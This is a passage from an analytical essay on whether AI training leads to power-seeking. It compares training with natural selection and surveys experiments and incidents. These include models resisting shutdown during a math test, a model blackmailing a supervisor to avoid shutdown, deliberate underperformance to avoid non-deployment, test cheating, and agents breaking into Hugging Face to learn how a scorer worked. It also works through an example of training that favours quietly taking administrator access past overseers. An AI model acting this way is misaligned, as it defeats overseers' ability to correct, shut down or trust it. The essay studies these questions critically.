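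Defenders of the argument can reply that the dangerous changes needn't be in the stored design. Parts wear out, robots meet unexpected conditions, and a factory can change its surroundings while its software stays the same. This is a good reply to the claim that protecting the software is enough. The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently, but a fault in the checking program could corrupt all of them at once.

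Selection can build on a change only if later machines inherit it. If a worn part makes one robot last longer, but the factory builds every new robot from the original design, the advantage ends with that robot. The change could persist in another way, for example if the robot altered its surroundings so that more robots like it survived there. Defenders of the claim that selection must produce power-seeking therefore need to show that this kind of inheritance would be common and that the machinery couldn't correct it.

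Opposing pressures can also outweigh selection. Suppose a variant makes 1.1 copies of itself for every one that an ordinary machine makes, but inspectors find and remove 20% of them. Each copy then leaves only 0.88 on average, so the variant dies out despite its advantage. The usual reply is that new variants keep arising, so one that the inspectors can't detect will eventually appear. How long this takes depends on how rare such variants are and how often new ones arise. If one variant in a billion can evade inspection and a thousand new variants arise each year, the first evader will take about a million years to appear on average. If a million arise each year, it will take about a thousand years. In the meantime, inspectors can get better at detecting variants, but the machines can also get better at producing new ones.

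### Certain in the end, but when?

Suppose uncontrolled change has a fixed chance *h* each year of making the world uninhabitable. The probability that this has happened after *t* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ, which approaches 100% as *t* grows, however small *h* is. The outcome is then certain in the long run, but it could take almost any length of time, depending on *h*.

| Chance each year | Probability within 500 years | Years until the probability reaches 50% |
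|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 39% | 693 |
| 1 in a million | 0.05% | about 690,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00005% | about 690 million |

Building such machinery would be indefensible at 1%, but at one in a billion, other things would probably decide humanity's fate long before the machinery did. A proof that the outcome is eventually certain doesn't show which of these rows we are in.

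Landry gives a timescale of under 500 years. If he is right, nobody can dismiss the danger as too remote to matter. But the estimate is a separate claim about how fast uncontrolled changes arise and accumulate, and it needs its own evidence. For the probability to reach 50% within 500 years, *h* has to be about 0.14%, and for it to reach 99%, about 0.9%. Showing that control can never be perfect doesn't establish either figure.

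Even eventual certainty depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of extinction is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, perhaps because the machinery gets better at correcting itself, the total probability never rises above about 2%. To show that extinction is eventually certain, Landry, Ellen and Petillo would have to rule out every way the yearly risk could keep falling this fast. Showing that the yearly risk can never reach zero isn't enough, because it never reaches zero in this example either.

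## How training a model differs from natural selection

Some writers also compare the training of a single AI system to the evolution of the human mind. Natural selection favored whatever led to more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. If training works similarly, developers could reward a system for one thing and end up with a system that wants another. Whether the comparison holds depends on what happens in a training run.

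### Pretraining and gradient descent

A language model starts as a network with random weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it repeatedly predicts how a piece of text continues. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example "The cat sat on the", where the next word is probably "mat". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word (or part of a word). The usual score for a prediction is the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A lower loss means a better prediction. The loss is 2.30 if *p* is 10% and 0.69 if *p* is 50%.

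Gradient descent then changes the weights to reduce the loss:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ − *η*∇*L*(*θ*ₜ)

Here *θ* is the list of all the weights, *L* is the loss, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. The gradient, ∇*L*, lists how steeply the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Subtracting it moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a model has only one weight, *w*, and chooses between "mat" and "roof", giving "mat" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). At *w* = 0 the probability is 50%. If the right word is "mat", the gradient is −0.5, so with a learning rate *η* of 1 the weight rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A second step raises the probability to 71%. Training a large model adjusts hundreds of billions of weights at once in the same way, over a vast amount of text.

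### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning. Now there may be no right answer to copy, so a person, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the update makes the actions in that attempt more or less likely. The simplest version of the rule is

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ + *ηR*∇ln *π*(*a* | *s*)

where *R* is the reward and *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a* in situation *s*.

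Suppose the one-weight model now has a 50% chance of asking the user a question and a 50% chance of guessing, and it asks. Training then changes the probability of asking next time, even if the model has no information about the training. The probability rises to 62% if the reward is 1, rises to 52.5% if the reward is 0.2, and falls to 38% if the reward is −1.

### Where the two processes differ

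| | Natural selection | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes, from one individual to another | Usually nothing, since there is one model | The actions that one model tries |
| What counts as doing well | Leaving more offspring | Predicting the text | Getting more reward |
| What changes as a result | Which genes are common | The model's weights | The model's weights |
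| Who chooses the environment | Nobody | Developers, who choose the text | Developers, who choose the tasks and rewards |
| Whether it must survive and reproduce | Yes | No | No, unless a task requires survival |

Natural selection affects minds much less directly than gradient descent does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned about advanced AI, explain this in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and natural selection could add only a few bits of information to it per generation. Those genes then influence how a brain grows, while gradient descent adjusts the network itself and can store far more information in a thousand steps than selection can in a thousand generations.

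A wolf that can't catch prey leaves no pups, but a model that answers badly gets slightly different weights and tries again. Training therefore doesn't reward staying in existence for its own sake, although a robot that loses its reward when someone switches it off may learn to avoid being switched off. Boudry and Friederich find it plausible that intelligent aliens would share human vices such as a hunger for dominance, because they would also have evolved through ruthless competition. Language models did not evolve this way, although they learn from text written by humans, who did.

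Some writers still defend the comparison between training and natural selection. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, points out that developers train a model first and use it afterwards, whereas people learn throughout their lives and from far less text than the whole internet. In the discussion of *Optimisation*, an essay on selection and prediction, a commenter likens gradient descent to selection among possible small steps. Both processes do improve behavior through many local changes, without anyone specifying what goes on inside the resulting mind.

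### The contraception analogy

People evolved desires, such as those for sex and sweet food, that usually helped them have descendants in the conditions of the time. They later invented reliable contraception, which lets them have sex without having children.

Many people use contraception even though they understand how evolution works. They know what natural selection favored, but most of them don't treat it as a reason to have as many children as possible. The analogy with training is strong because it suggests that an AI system intelligent enough to work out what its training rewarded might still not adopt that as its goal.

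The mismatch would also have been hard to spot in advance, because before contraception a desire for sex and a desire for descendants led to much the same behavior. The CoinRun agent's mistake was just as hard to spot until researchers moved the coin.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes problems with proxies from problems with search. A proxy problem occurs when developers score the wrong thing, as they did with the boat that collected points without winning the race. A search problem occurs when the score is right but training finds a system that does well for some other reason. Contraception illustrates the search problem, which a better scoring rule wouldn't necessarily prevent.

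*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution isn't a person and has no goals for humans to betray. It also explains how to restate the argument without such goals. In that version, reproduction plays the role of the loss function, people don't want to minimize that loss, and so AI systems won't want to minimize theirs. But this generalizes from one case to all AI systems.

### How certain Yudkowsky and Soares are

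In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares state flatly that everyone dies if people build superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's. They don't claim strict necessity, because they think people can refuse to build it.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in the online supplement that evolution would "almost certainly" have different results if it ran again from around the jellyfish stage. They find it "pretty predictable" that gradient descent won't arrive at the same solutions as evolution. They are less sure how AI will overcome the limits it still has compared with human thinking, but they expect it to do so sooner or later unless the international community acts.

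The supplement uses the differences between training and evolution as well as the similarities. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the supplement, suggests that our ancestors used their own brains as models for predicting other people's, which may be why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. The supplement's comparison of natural selection with gradient descent argues that a small genome couldn't encode a complete guide to when lying is safe, and that real honesty was a simpler way to look honest. A language model has room for vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly talk without being friendly, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

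A model can predict what a kind person or a tyrant would say without caring about people or wanting to rule them, so neither friendly nor hostile talk is proof of what the model wants.

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend using biological analogies with care. One can consistently use evolution to show that a mind can want something its training didn't reward, and use the differences between evolution and AI training to argue that an AI won't want what people want. But neither claim implies that it will want power. A system that cared only about listing prime numbers would lack human values, but whether it sought power would depend on how it went about listing them and what else it could do.

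A system that lacks human values may not be dangerous. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AI systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". Similarly, an accountant can keep honest books without loving accountancy. But the inputs that matter may include some that nobody could test in advance. Contraception is an example from natural selection, because human sexual desire evolved before modern contraception existed and now leads to reproduction less reliably.

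### What evolution actually trained

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputes a related use of the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly grow much faster than before, as human abilities did when civilization developed. Pope argues that human abilities sped up for reasons specific to evolution. Each animal learned a great deal during its life, but nearly all of it was lost when the animal died, and only small changes in the genes carried over. Once people could pass on what they learned, progress sped up greatly. In AI training, the weights already retain what the model learned in earlier steps.

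The same distinction affects the contraception analogy. Evolution shaped how human brains learn and what they find rewarding, but people develop their particular values by learning from their own experience. Someone who grows up in a world with contraception is more like a second model trained in different conditions than like a finished model moved into a new situation.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that explaining one historical development is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether. If it were, we would also have to discard most arguments that predict one case from similar cases. This is right, but an explanation can help show which cases are similar. If a steel bridge collapsed because it rusted, the collapse tells us little about wooden bridges, though it may tell us something about how bridges are inspected.

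Steven Byrnes makes a broader objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He identifies three assumptions in the usual comparison between evolution and the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level abilities: an automated process searches for the system, that process does most of the design work, and the finished system can think without it. He expects at least one of these to fail. People who wanted to fly studied wings and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of machines.

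Byrnes prefers to compare the human genome to the code that engineers write. Training then corresponds to the learning a person does during life, and the engineers play the role of evolution. In support, he notes that the genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to store most of what an adult knows.

Byrnes's forecast has held up only in part. Engineers still design the learning algorithms, as he expected. But language models now work through long problems using their own earlier output, while their weights stay fixed. This is closer to a case he thought unlikely, in which training produces a system that starts with a lot of knowledge and can extend it without further training. He accepted that the evolution analogy might be reasonable in that case. He also said he had no idea whether AI would be easier or harder to make safe in the scenario he expected.

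His comparison doesn't remove the mismatch between what a process rewards and what a mind wants, either. People like sweet things because sweetness once indicated useful food, but that taste now leads them to buy cola. Programmers who write a reward function have the same problem. They choose what to reward in the situations they foresee, and the system then learns to do things they didn't foresee.

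### Choosing the reward

Developers have advantages that evolution lacked. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, by a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares, extends the comparison with dog breeding to the training of a single model, since trainers choose both the environment and what to reward. Human genes contain no concept of reproductive fitness, and people took thousands of years to develop one. A language model can already describe what its developers want from it, so training might be able to connect its concept of what they want to its behavior.

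The critic accepts that understanding a goal is different from adopting it. But the essay goes too far in claiming that developers have complete control over the reward. Developers control the scoring rule, but they can't foresee everything it will strengthen. The critic gives the example of developers who want users to enjoy talking to a model, which may then confirm a distressed user's delusions.

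Alexander Turner objects in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes a system's behavior but isn't necessarily what the system wants. In the reinforcement learning rule, the reward, *R*, determines how much the weights change after an action, but the rule doesn't require the policy to contain a desire for reward. Similarly, a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting may learn to like sitting, to obey its owner or to look for biscuits.

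Turner's point weakens the contraception analogy. The counterpart of a person who doesn't care about reproduction is an AI system that doesn't care about its reward. Developers might be glad to have such a system, because one that cared only about reward might try to take control of the scoring. They still need to know what the system cares about instead of its reward.

But the rule doesn't prevent a system from wanting reward. A model that understands it is in training may get high scores by trying to score well, and training will then strengthen that tendency. So Turner has shown that a desire for reward isn't inevitable, but how common it will be is still an open question.

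### What one historical case can establish

Humans use contraception even though natural selection favored reproduction, so a process that favors one outcome can produce an intelligent mind that wants something else. This one example is enough to refute the claim that rewarding the right behavior must produce the right goal.

Getting a probability from a single case is much harder. Suppose we start with no idea how often such mismatches occur and treat every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *k* mismatches in *n* cases, the probability of a mismatch in the next one is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Human evolution alone gives 2/3. If we add dog breeding as a case without a mismatch, the probability falls to 1/2. Someone whose earlier evidence was equivalent to two mismatches in ten cases would raise their estimate from 20% to only 27% after learning about contraception.

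These figures also depend on treating a training run as the same kind of case as human evolution, which Pope and Byrnes dispute. The less similar we think the two are, the less we should change the estimate.

Human evolution is a single case, and no number of past cases could establish strict necessity. Establishing even conditional necessity would require a reason, such as a proof, why training under certain conditions must produce a mismatch. The mismatch would also have to involve power. Human evolution provides mixed evidence for that, since some people devote their lives to gaining power over others and many show little interest in it.

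### What carries over without the analogy

A better argument for power-seeking starts from how reinforcement learning works. Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, assumes that people will configure AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably. This process will strengthen behavior that completes tasks reliably and extend it to new situations. If gaining power is part of that behavior, training can strengthen power-seeking too, and the system may eventually seek power for its own sake.

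Suppose an agent repairs software and gets a reward of 1 for each success. It succeeds 60% of the time if it stays within its permissions and 90% of the time if it first gives itself administrator access. Initially, it takes the extra access in 1% of attempts. Under the rule above, with *η* = 1 and random variation averaged out, it will take the extra access half the time after about 360 updates and 99% of the time after about 720. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the agent having a long-term plan.

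The result depends on several conditions, including that the access is available during training. If it isn't, training can't reward the agent for taking it, although the agent might still learn a broader habit from other tasks.

The agent also has to try taking administrator access before training can reinforce it. If it initially takes the access in one attempt in a million, the same rule needs about 3.3 million updates to raise that rate to half. Initial rarity slows natural selection much less. A variant with the same 90-to-60 advantage would spread from 1% of a population to more than half in 12 generations, and from one in a million to more than half in 35, unless chance eliminated it early. Developers still can't rely on the behavior being rare at first, because pretraining may have taught the model that administrator access is useful.

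For training to reinforce taking the access, doing so must also bring more reward, after any penalties. If overseers catch more than a third of attempts and give them a score of zero, the 90% success rate falls below the 60% the agent gets without the access, and training makes the behavior rarer. But if overseers catch only the obvious attempts, training can encourage hidden ones. Suppose overseers catch the agent half the time when it takes the access openly and a tenth of the time when it does so quietly. The success rates are then 45% and 81%, so training discourages the open method and encourages the quiet one.

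Finally, the tendency has to extend beyond the training tasks. The rules "take administrator access when this kind of repair needs it" and "take whatever access is available" might lead to identical behavior during training, in which case they would earn the same rewards. An agent that learns the first rule seeks power only for those repairs, while one that learns the second may also take access unrelated to its task.

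When all these conditions hold, reinforcement learning should strengthen power-seeking, and the argument for this doesn't rely on a comparison to evolution. But how often the conditions hold, and how far the learned behavior generalizes, are empirical questions. Gaining access to a server also takes far less power than disempowering humanity.

### Power-seeking that serves no further goal

A system might also seek power because it is imitating someone who does. According to Understanding AI, a model that has only been pretrained has no default personality and learns to mimic the author of whatever text it receives. One such model identified a journalist from 143 words of an article it had never seen. Later training teaches the model to play one character most of the time, usually a friendly assistant, but it can still switch to others.

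In February 2024, a user told Microsoft's chatbot Copilot that he didn't like its new name, "SupremacyAGI", or being legally required to worship it, and asked if he could still call it Copilot. He had made up both the name and the law. The chatbot replied that it was his superior and master, and it threatened another user with torture and death for disobedience. Microsoft fixed the problem within days.

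The most likely explanation is that the prompt resembled a story about a tyrannical machine, and the model continued the story. This explanation doesn't require the model to have had a goal that threats would help it achieve. The incident is also not strong evidence that the model would have seized power if it could, since writing a villain's lines is different from acting on them. But the difference is smaller when a model can run commands. If it plays a character who would break into a computer, and writes the command to do so, the computer may carry out the command whether or not the model really wants anything.

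In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) argues that both personas and reinforcement learning can give models a tendency to seek power for its own sake. He contrasts this with the usual scenario, in which a system seeks power because it has calculated that its chance of success is reasonable. Taylor thinks models may become very good at well-defined tasks such as hacking while remaining bad at judging whether those tasks serve a larger plan. A model could then carry out dangerous steps in a plan that has no plausible chance of working.

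Suppose a model decides to take over a country and begins by shutting down a hospital's network. Even if every later step fails, the hospital still loses its network. Taylor therefore expects the danger from failed takeover attempts to arrive earlier than the danger from systems capable of a successful one. His three scenarios show how such failures could happen, but not how often they will.

He recommends paying more attention to what he calls option control, which means limiting what a system can do. A model without access to the hospital's network can't shut the network down, whether it is pursuing a goal, repeating a habit or playing a villain. But convincing a model that it can't win may do little good if the chance of winning wasn't why it tried.

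## What experiments on trained models show

Researchers have begun to test whether language models seek power in practice. They typically give a model a task in a setting where staying switched on, breaking a rule or gaining extra access would help it finish.

### What a single result can decide

If even one AI system with a goal accepts shutdown when it could have resisted, then the claim that every such system resists is false. That example wouldn't refute a claim limited to systems far more capable than today's. A single case of resistance shows that resistance is possible, but not how common it is.

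A model that behaves well in many test runs may still behave badly at a low rate. If a model resists with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing no resistance in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is roughly the highest rate that still fits the result at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model that never resists in 1,000 runs could still resist 0.3% of the time, or 30,000 times in ten million uses. To rule out a rate above one in a million at the same confidence, researchers would need about three million runs with no resistance.

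The rule applies only if the tests resemble the situations the model will face later. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, mention an experiment in which models, when asked, could reliably tell test conversations from real ones. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, repeating the test won't show how it behaves elsewhere.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worry more about reading too much into bad behavior than too little. They compare research on AI "scheming" to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Several chimpanzees seemed to be learning to sign, until the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between his chimp Nim and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

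Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability (being able to do something) from propensity (tending to do it). In one experiment they discuss, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs" and said that "nothing else matters". Some models then took unethical actions that served the goal. This is good evidence of capability but weak evidence of propensity, because the researchers had practically told the models to act this way.

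In a more informative experiment, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research, and in some runs also told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The same model did worse with this warning than without it, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Deliberately failing a test to keep working on mathematics is a clear example of pursuing an instrumental goal, though the researchers supplied both the final goal and the reason to cheat.

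### Shutdown in the middle of a math test

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines what he considers the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance so far, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. They gave thirteen leading models a list of math problems and a command for requesting the next one. Partway through, they told each model that its next request would run a script that switched it off. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

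The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that this applied even if shutdown interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Telling it that the shutdown instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered the rate to 2%.

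The models prevented a shutdown that would have stopped them from finishing their task, which resembles Russell's example of the coffee robot. But a model whose only goal was to do what the user asked might have done the same, because the user had asked for answers to all the problems and hadn't said that shutting down mattered more.

Changing the instructions helps show whether a model resisted shutdown because it was set on finishing the problems whatever the user wanted, or because it was trying to follow instructions and misjudged which one came first. GPT-5 stopped resisting when it was asked to comply with shutdown. That suggests it had misjudged the instructions, since the request shouldn't have made much difference to a model set on finishing. This explanation works less well for Grok 4, which kept resisting most of the time after two clear requests.

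A follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, which Thorstad also describes, found that the models' remaining confusion was partly about how to comply. Resistance disappeared when the researchers told three leading models that the way to shut down was to keep requesting problems. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they were being shut down so they could be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system.

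That second result is hard to reconcile with a desire to survive for its own sake, since the models had just learned that they would be destroyed. It fits better with a desire to survive as a means to another goal. A model that only wanted the problems solved could leave them to a better replacement, much as the coffee robot can leave the errand to a reliable colleague. But the simplest explanation is that the models now understood what the user wanted and why.

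Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future models probably will too unless people intervene. He denies that the experiment shows they would resist when they were about to cause an existential catastrophe. The only task was solving math problems, and nobody would have been harmed if a model had kept going. A model that cared about people's welfare therefore had no particular reason to allow shutdown in the test, but would have a very strong reason to allow it if it were about to cause a catastrophe.

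He is less convincing when he says that the problem is largely Grok 4 and that the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is fair for the versions in which the researchers asked the models to comply. Without that request, two other models resisted at least 88% of the time, and people who deploy AI systems won't always remember to include it. The three models that resisted most were also the most capable, which is somewhat worrying, although three models from two companies are too few to establish a trend.

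### Blackmail and missing exits

Anthropic's study of what it calls agentic misalignment put models in more dramatic situations. In the best-known one, Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown.

The blackmail served a purpose, since it might have kept the model running. But *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that researchers in this area often tried to provoke rare behavior by removing every ethical option, choosing goals that encouraged the behavior, or announcing an imminent shutdown. It adds that Anthropic had not observed the blackmail in practice.

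Removing the ethical options is a reasonable way to test a model, just as engineers test bridges with loads they hope no bridge will ever carry. But the resulting rate applies only when a model is cornered in this way, so we can't use it as a forecast without knowing how often that happens. Suppose a model blackmails someone in half of such situations, and one deployment in 100,000 leads to one. The overall rate would be only one in 200,000, but 100 million deployments would still lead to about 500 cases of blackmail.

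Another possible explanation is that the model is imitating fiction. A secret affair, a deadline and incriminating emails resemble the plot of a thriller, and a model trained on many thrillers can predict what usually comes next. Researchers can check this by changing one part of the scenario at a time. If the model still threatens the supervisor when nobody plans to shut it down, it isn't making the threat to avoid being shut down. If it stops when the leverage is a dull accounting error instead of an affair, the resemblance to a thriller probably explains much of the behavior.

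Some test designs make imitation more likely. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) gave models a role, a scenario and exactly two choices, then asked each model to write both the "superficial thoughts" it would show to users and its "true inner thoughts", which nobody would ever know. Asking for both practically invites the model to play a character with something to hide.

*Survive at All Costs* also uses a loose scoring rule. It counts an answer as driven by self-preservation if the final decision in either version helps to keep the model running. If each version had an independent 10% chance of this, 19% of answers would count. When one of two options preserves the model, a model choosing at random would pick it half the time. A high score is therefore weak evidence about motives unless it is well above what guessing would produce.

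### Walking into the poison

Making survival conflict with the task is a cleaner test of whether a model values survival for its own sake. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) did this in a simulated world. Researchers told agents run by language models to fetch treasure from the north, and in some runs the only route led through a lethal poison zone.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* claims to offer the first evidence of "genuine survival instincts" in language model agents, because certain models put their own existence ahead of cooperation when threatened. Danger affected how well the agents followed their instruction overall, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed it 100% of the time.

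Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will protect itself when this helps it achieve its goal. If the agent must cross the poison to reach its goal, staying safe guarantees failure, so the larger models' obedience is compatible with the thesis, but it counts against the idea that these models have a strong survival drive. The behavior of the models that avoided the poison is harder to interpret. They may have valued survival, worked out that a dead agent can't bring back treasure, or played the way people usually play games with poison in them.

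### What one added sentence can do

If a model's power-seeking comes from a fixed goal, instructions should have a limited effect on that behavior. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) measured this effect in six versions of Qwen3, a family of openly available models. Each version was given 76 scenarios designed to elicit behavior such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself and evading monitoring.

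He added one of two short passages to each scenario. One encouraged the model to keep working without interruption and hold on to the resources it needed. The other told it to be transparent and to accept being overridden, and forbade behavior such as deception and resisting shutdown. He then used another language model to judge whether each response proposed or endorsed an instrumental strategy.

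"Base" models in the table have only been pretrained. "Instruct" models have been trained to follow instructions, and "Thinking" models are optimized for longer reasoning. The sizes are in billions of weights.

| Model | Instrumental responses when encouraged | Instrumental responses when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
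| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

These are large differences for such a small change. The models trained to follow instructions responded most strongly in both directions, as we would expect if they were mainly following the text they were given. The base models also produced many instrumental responses when encouraged, even though nobody had trained them to complete tasks. Pretraining on human writing seems to be enough for a model to describe these strategies, though carrying them out is harder.

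Hoscilowicz also reports that the larger Instruct and Thinking models produced fewer forbidden responses than the smaller ones, and he argues that greater capability needn't make a model harder to control. The evidence for this is weak. The percentages for the Instruct models correspond to two and three responses out of 71, a difference of one response, and he warns against reading much into differences of a few percentage points.

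The results also don't include a version with neither passage, so they show how much instructions can change the models' behavior but not what the models do by default. Easy steering also has a drawback, because if a developer can suppress power-seeking with one sentence, a criminal can use the same method to bring it out.

The table also offers a rough look at whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The Thinking models gave more instrumental responses than the Instruct models when the instructions forbade them. When the instructions encouraged them, the smaller Thinking model gave more and the larger one gave fewer. Even a consistent pattern wouldn't have settled the question, because the models are finished products that may differ in many other ways. A proper test would train the same model with and without reinforcement learning and keep everything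 else the same.

### Whether the failures point in one direction

An agent that pursues power to achieve a goal should do so fairly consistently. In a paper presented at a conference in April 2026, Anthropic researchers asked whether models fail consistently or at random. According to Kinne's *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (2026), they split errors into bias (being wrong in the same direction each time) and variance (being wrong in different directions).

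Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. The Anthropic researchers found that variance accounted for more of the error as tasks got harder. They predicted that future AI systems would sometimes cause industrial accidents but be less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

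Kinne accepts the measurements but not the prediction. The method needs questions with known right answers, which most of the situations where people worry about AI don't have. The result is also hard to apply to power-seeking, because actions can be inconsistent even when the goal behind them is consistent, as when a burglar tries a window one night and a door the next. To detect a consistent goal, researchers would have to measure where a model's different actions lead rather than how similar the actions are.

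### How good the evidence is overall

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole ability in question, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment.

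They graded the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is not an estimate of its probability. They gave the same grade to the evidence for self-preservation, strategic deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring). They called the evidence on whether models can replicate autonomously "speculative", because the two studies they found had conflicting results.

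None of the 19 studies did well on whether its findings would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous behavior, since nobody can responsibly let an AI system try to escape human control in the real world. They also say they chose studies partly for their influence. Striking results attract more attention than null results, so the collection probably leaned toward alarming findings, but it still received only a weak grade.

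### What happened outside the experiments

Some of the evidence available by October 2026 was unplanned. According to *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat on its tests 7.8% of the time and OpenAI's Sol 12.6% of the time. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the July break-in at Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer of their cybersecurity test worked.

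This partly addresses the complaint that the experiments are artificial, because the agents attacked a real company. But 700 out of 1,200 agents, or 58%, isn't a good basis for estimating a rate. The agents were communicating with one another, so they were closer to one large observation than to 1,200 separate ones.

Commentators mostly agree that the agents were trying to succeed at the test, but disagree about what that means. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* calls their behavior obedience rather than rebellion, because people had assigned the goal. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* anticipates this argument and says misalignment was always going to work this way. In the standard thought experiment, an AI system destroys the world because someone told it to make paperclips.

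On this point Astral Codex Ten is right, because instrumental convergence doesn't depend on whether an agent chose its goal. Russell's coffee-fetching robot, for example, didn't choose its goal. But Social Europe also reports that some agents ended their own runs to give the others information, and that a minority refused to take part because they considered it unethical. Ending a run is odd for a system whose main goal is survival, but it makes sense if survival matters only as a means to the group's success. The refusals are another counterexample to the claim that every agent will seek power when it helps.

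Learned habit is another possible cause. According to Social Europe, earlier training had reinforced the hacking and the coordination. If so, the agents may have repeated what had worked before instead of reasoning about what their goal required.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, draws a more pessimistic conclusion. According to the summary of his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), current training methods produce models whose goal is to get high scores, and penalizing cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

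Those exceptions are large, and in Thorstad's terms they separate goal pursuit from catastrophic goal pursuit. The agents sought access they weren't supposed to have, but for a limited purpose, and nothing suggests that they sought more after achieving that purpose. Christiano could fairly answer that a more ambitious task might have given them a reason to seek more.

Others object to how people describe the incident. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a popular account in which "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, sides with the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things but found the language dangerously misleading. Researchers who watched Nim the chimp made a similar mistake. The wording matters here because a word like "civilization" suggests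 shared long-term aims that nobody has shown the agents had.

### Whether the thesis predicted any of this

Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) describes METR's findings as "exactly what has been predicted" on several levels. Arepo's *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (October 2026) takes the opposite view and criticizes how people have applied the instrumental convergence thesis to the Hugging Face attack.

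Arepo, who disclaims expertise in the field, makes three main criticisms of instrumental convergence. It is a sweeping prediction made before there was any evidence, and such predictions rarely succeed. Its definition has been so unclear that it may never have predicted anything about the real world. And even on the most charitable reading, its predictions are much worse than a good general model of AI behavior should produce. Arepo suspects the definition can't be repaired and wants to replace the thesis with something better grounded in evidence.

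The complaint about vagueness is largely fair. Bostrom's official wording uses "many" and "likely", so it fits an incident in which 700 agents join an attack and 500 don't, but it would also fit one in which 500 join and 700 don't.

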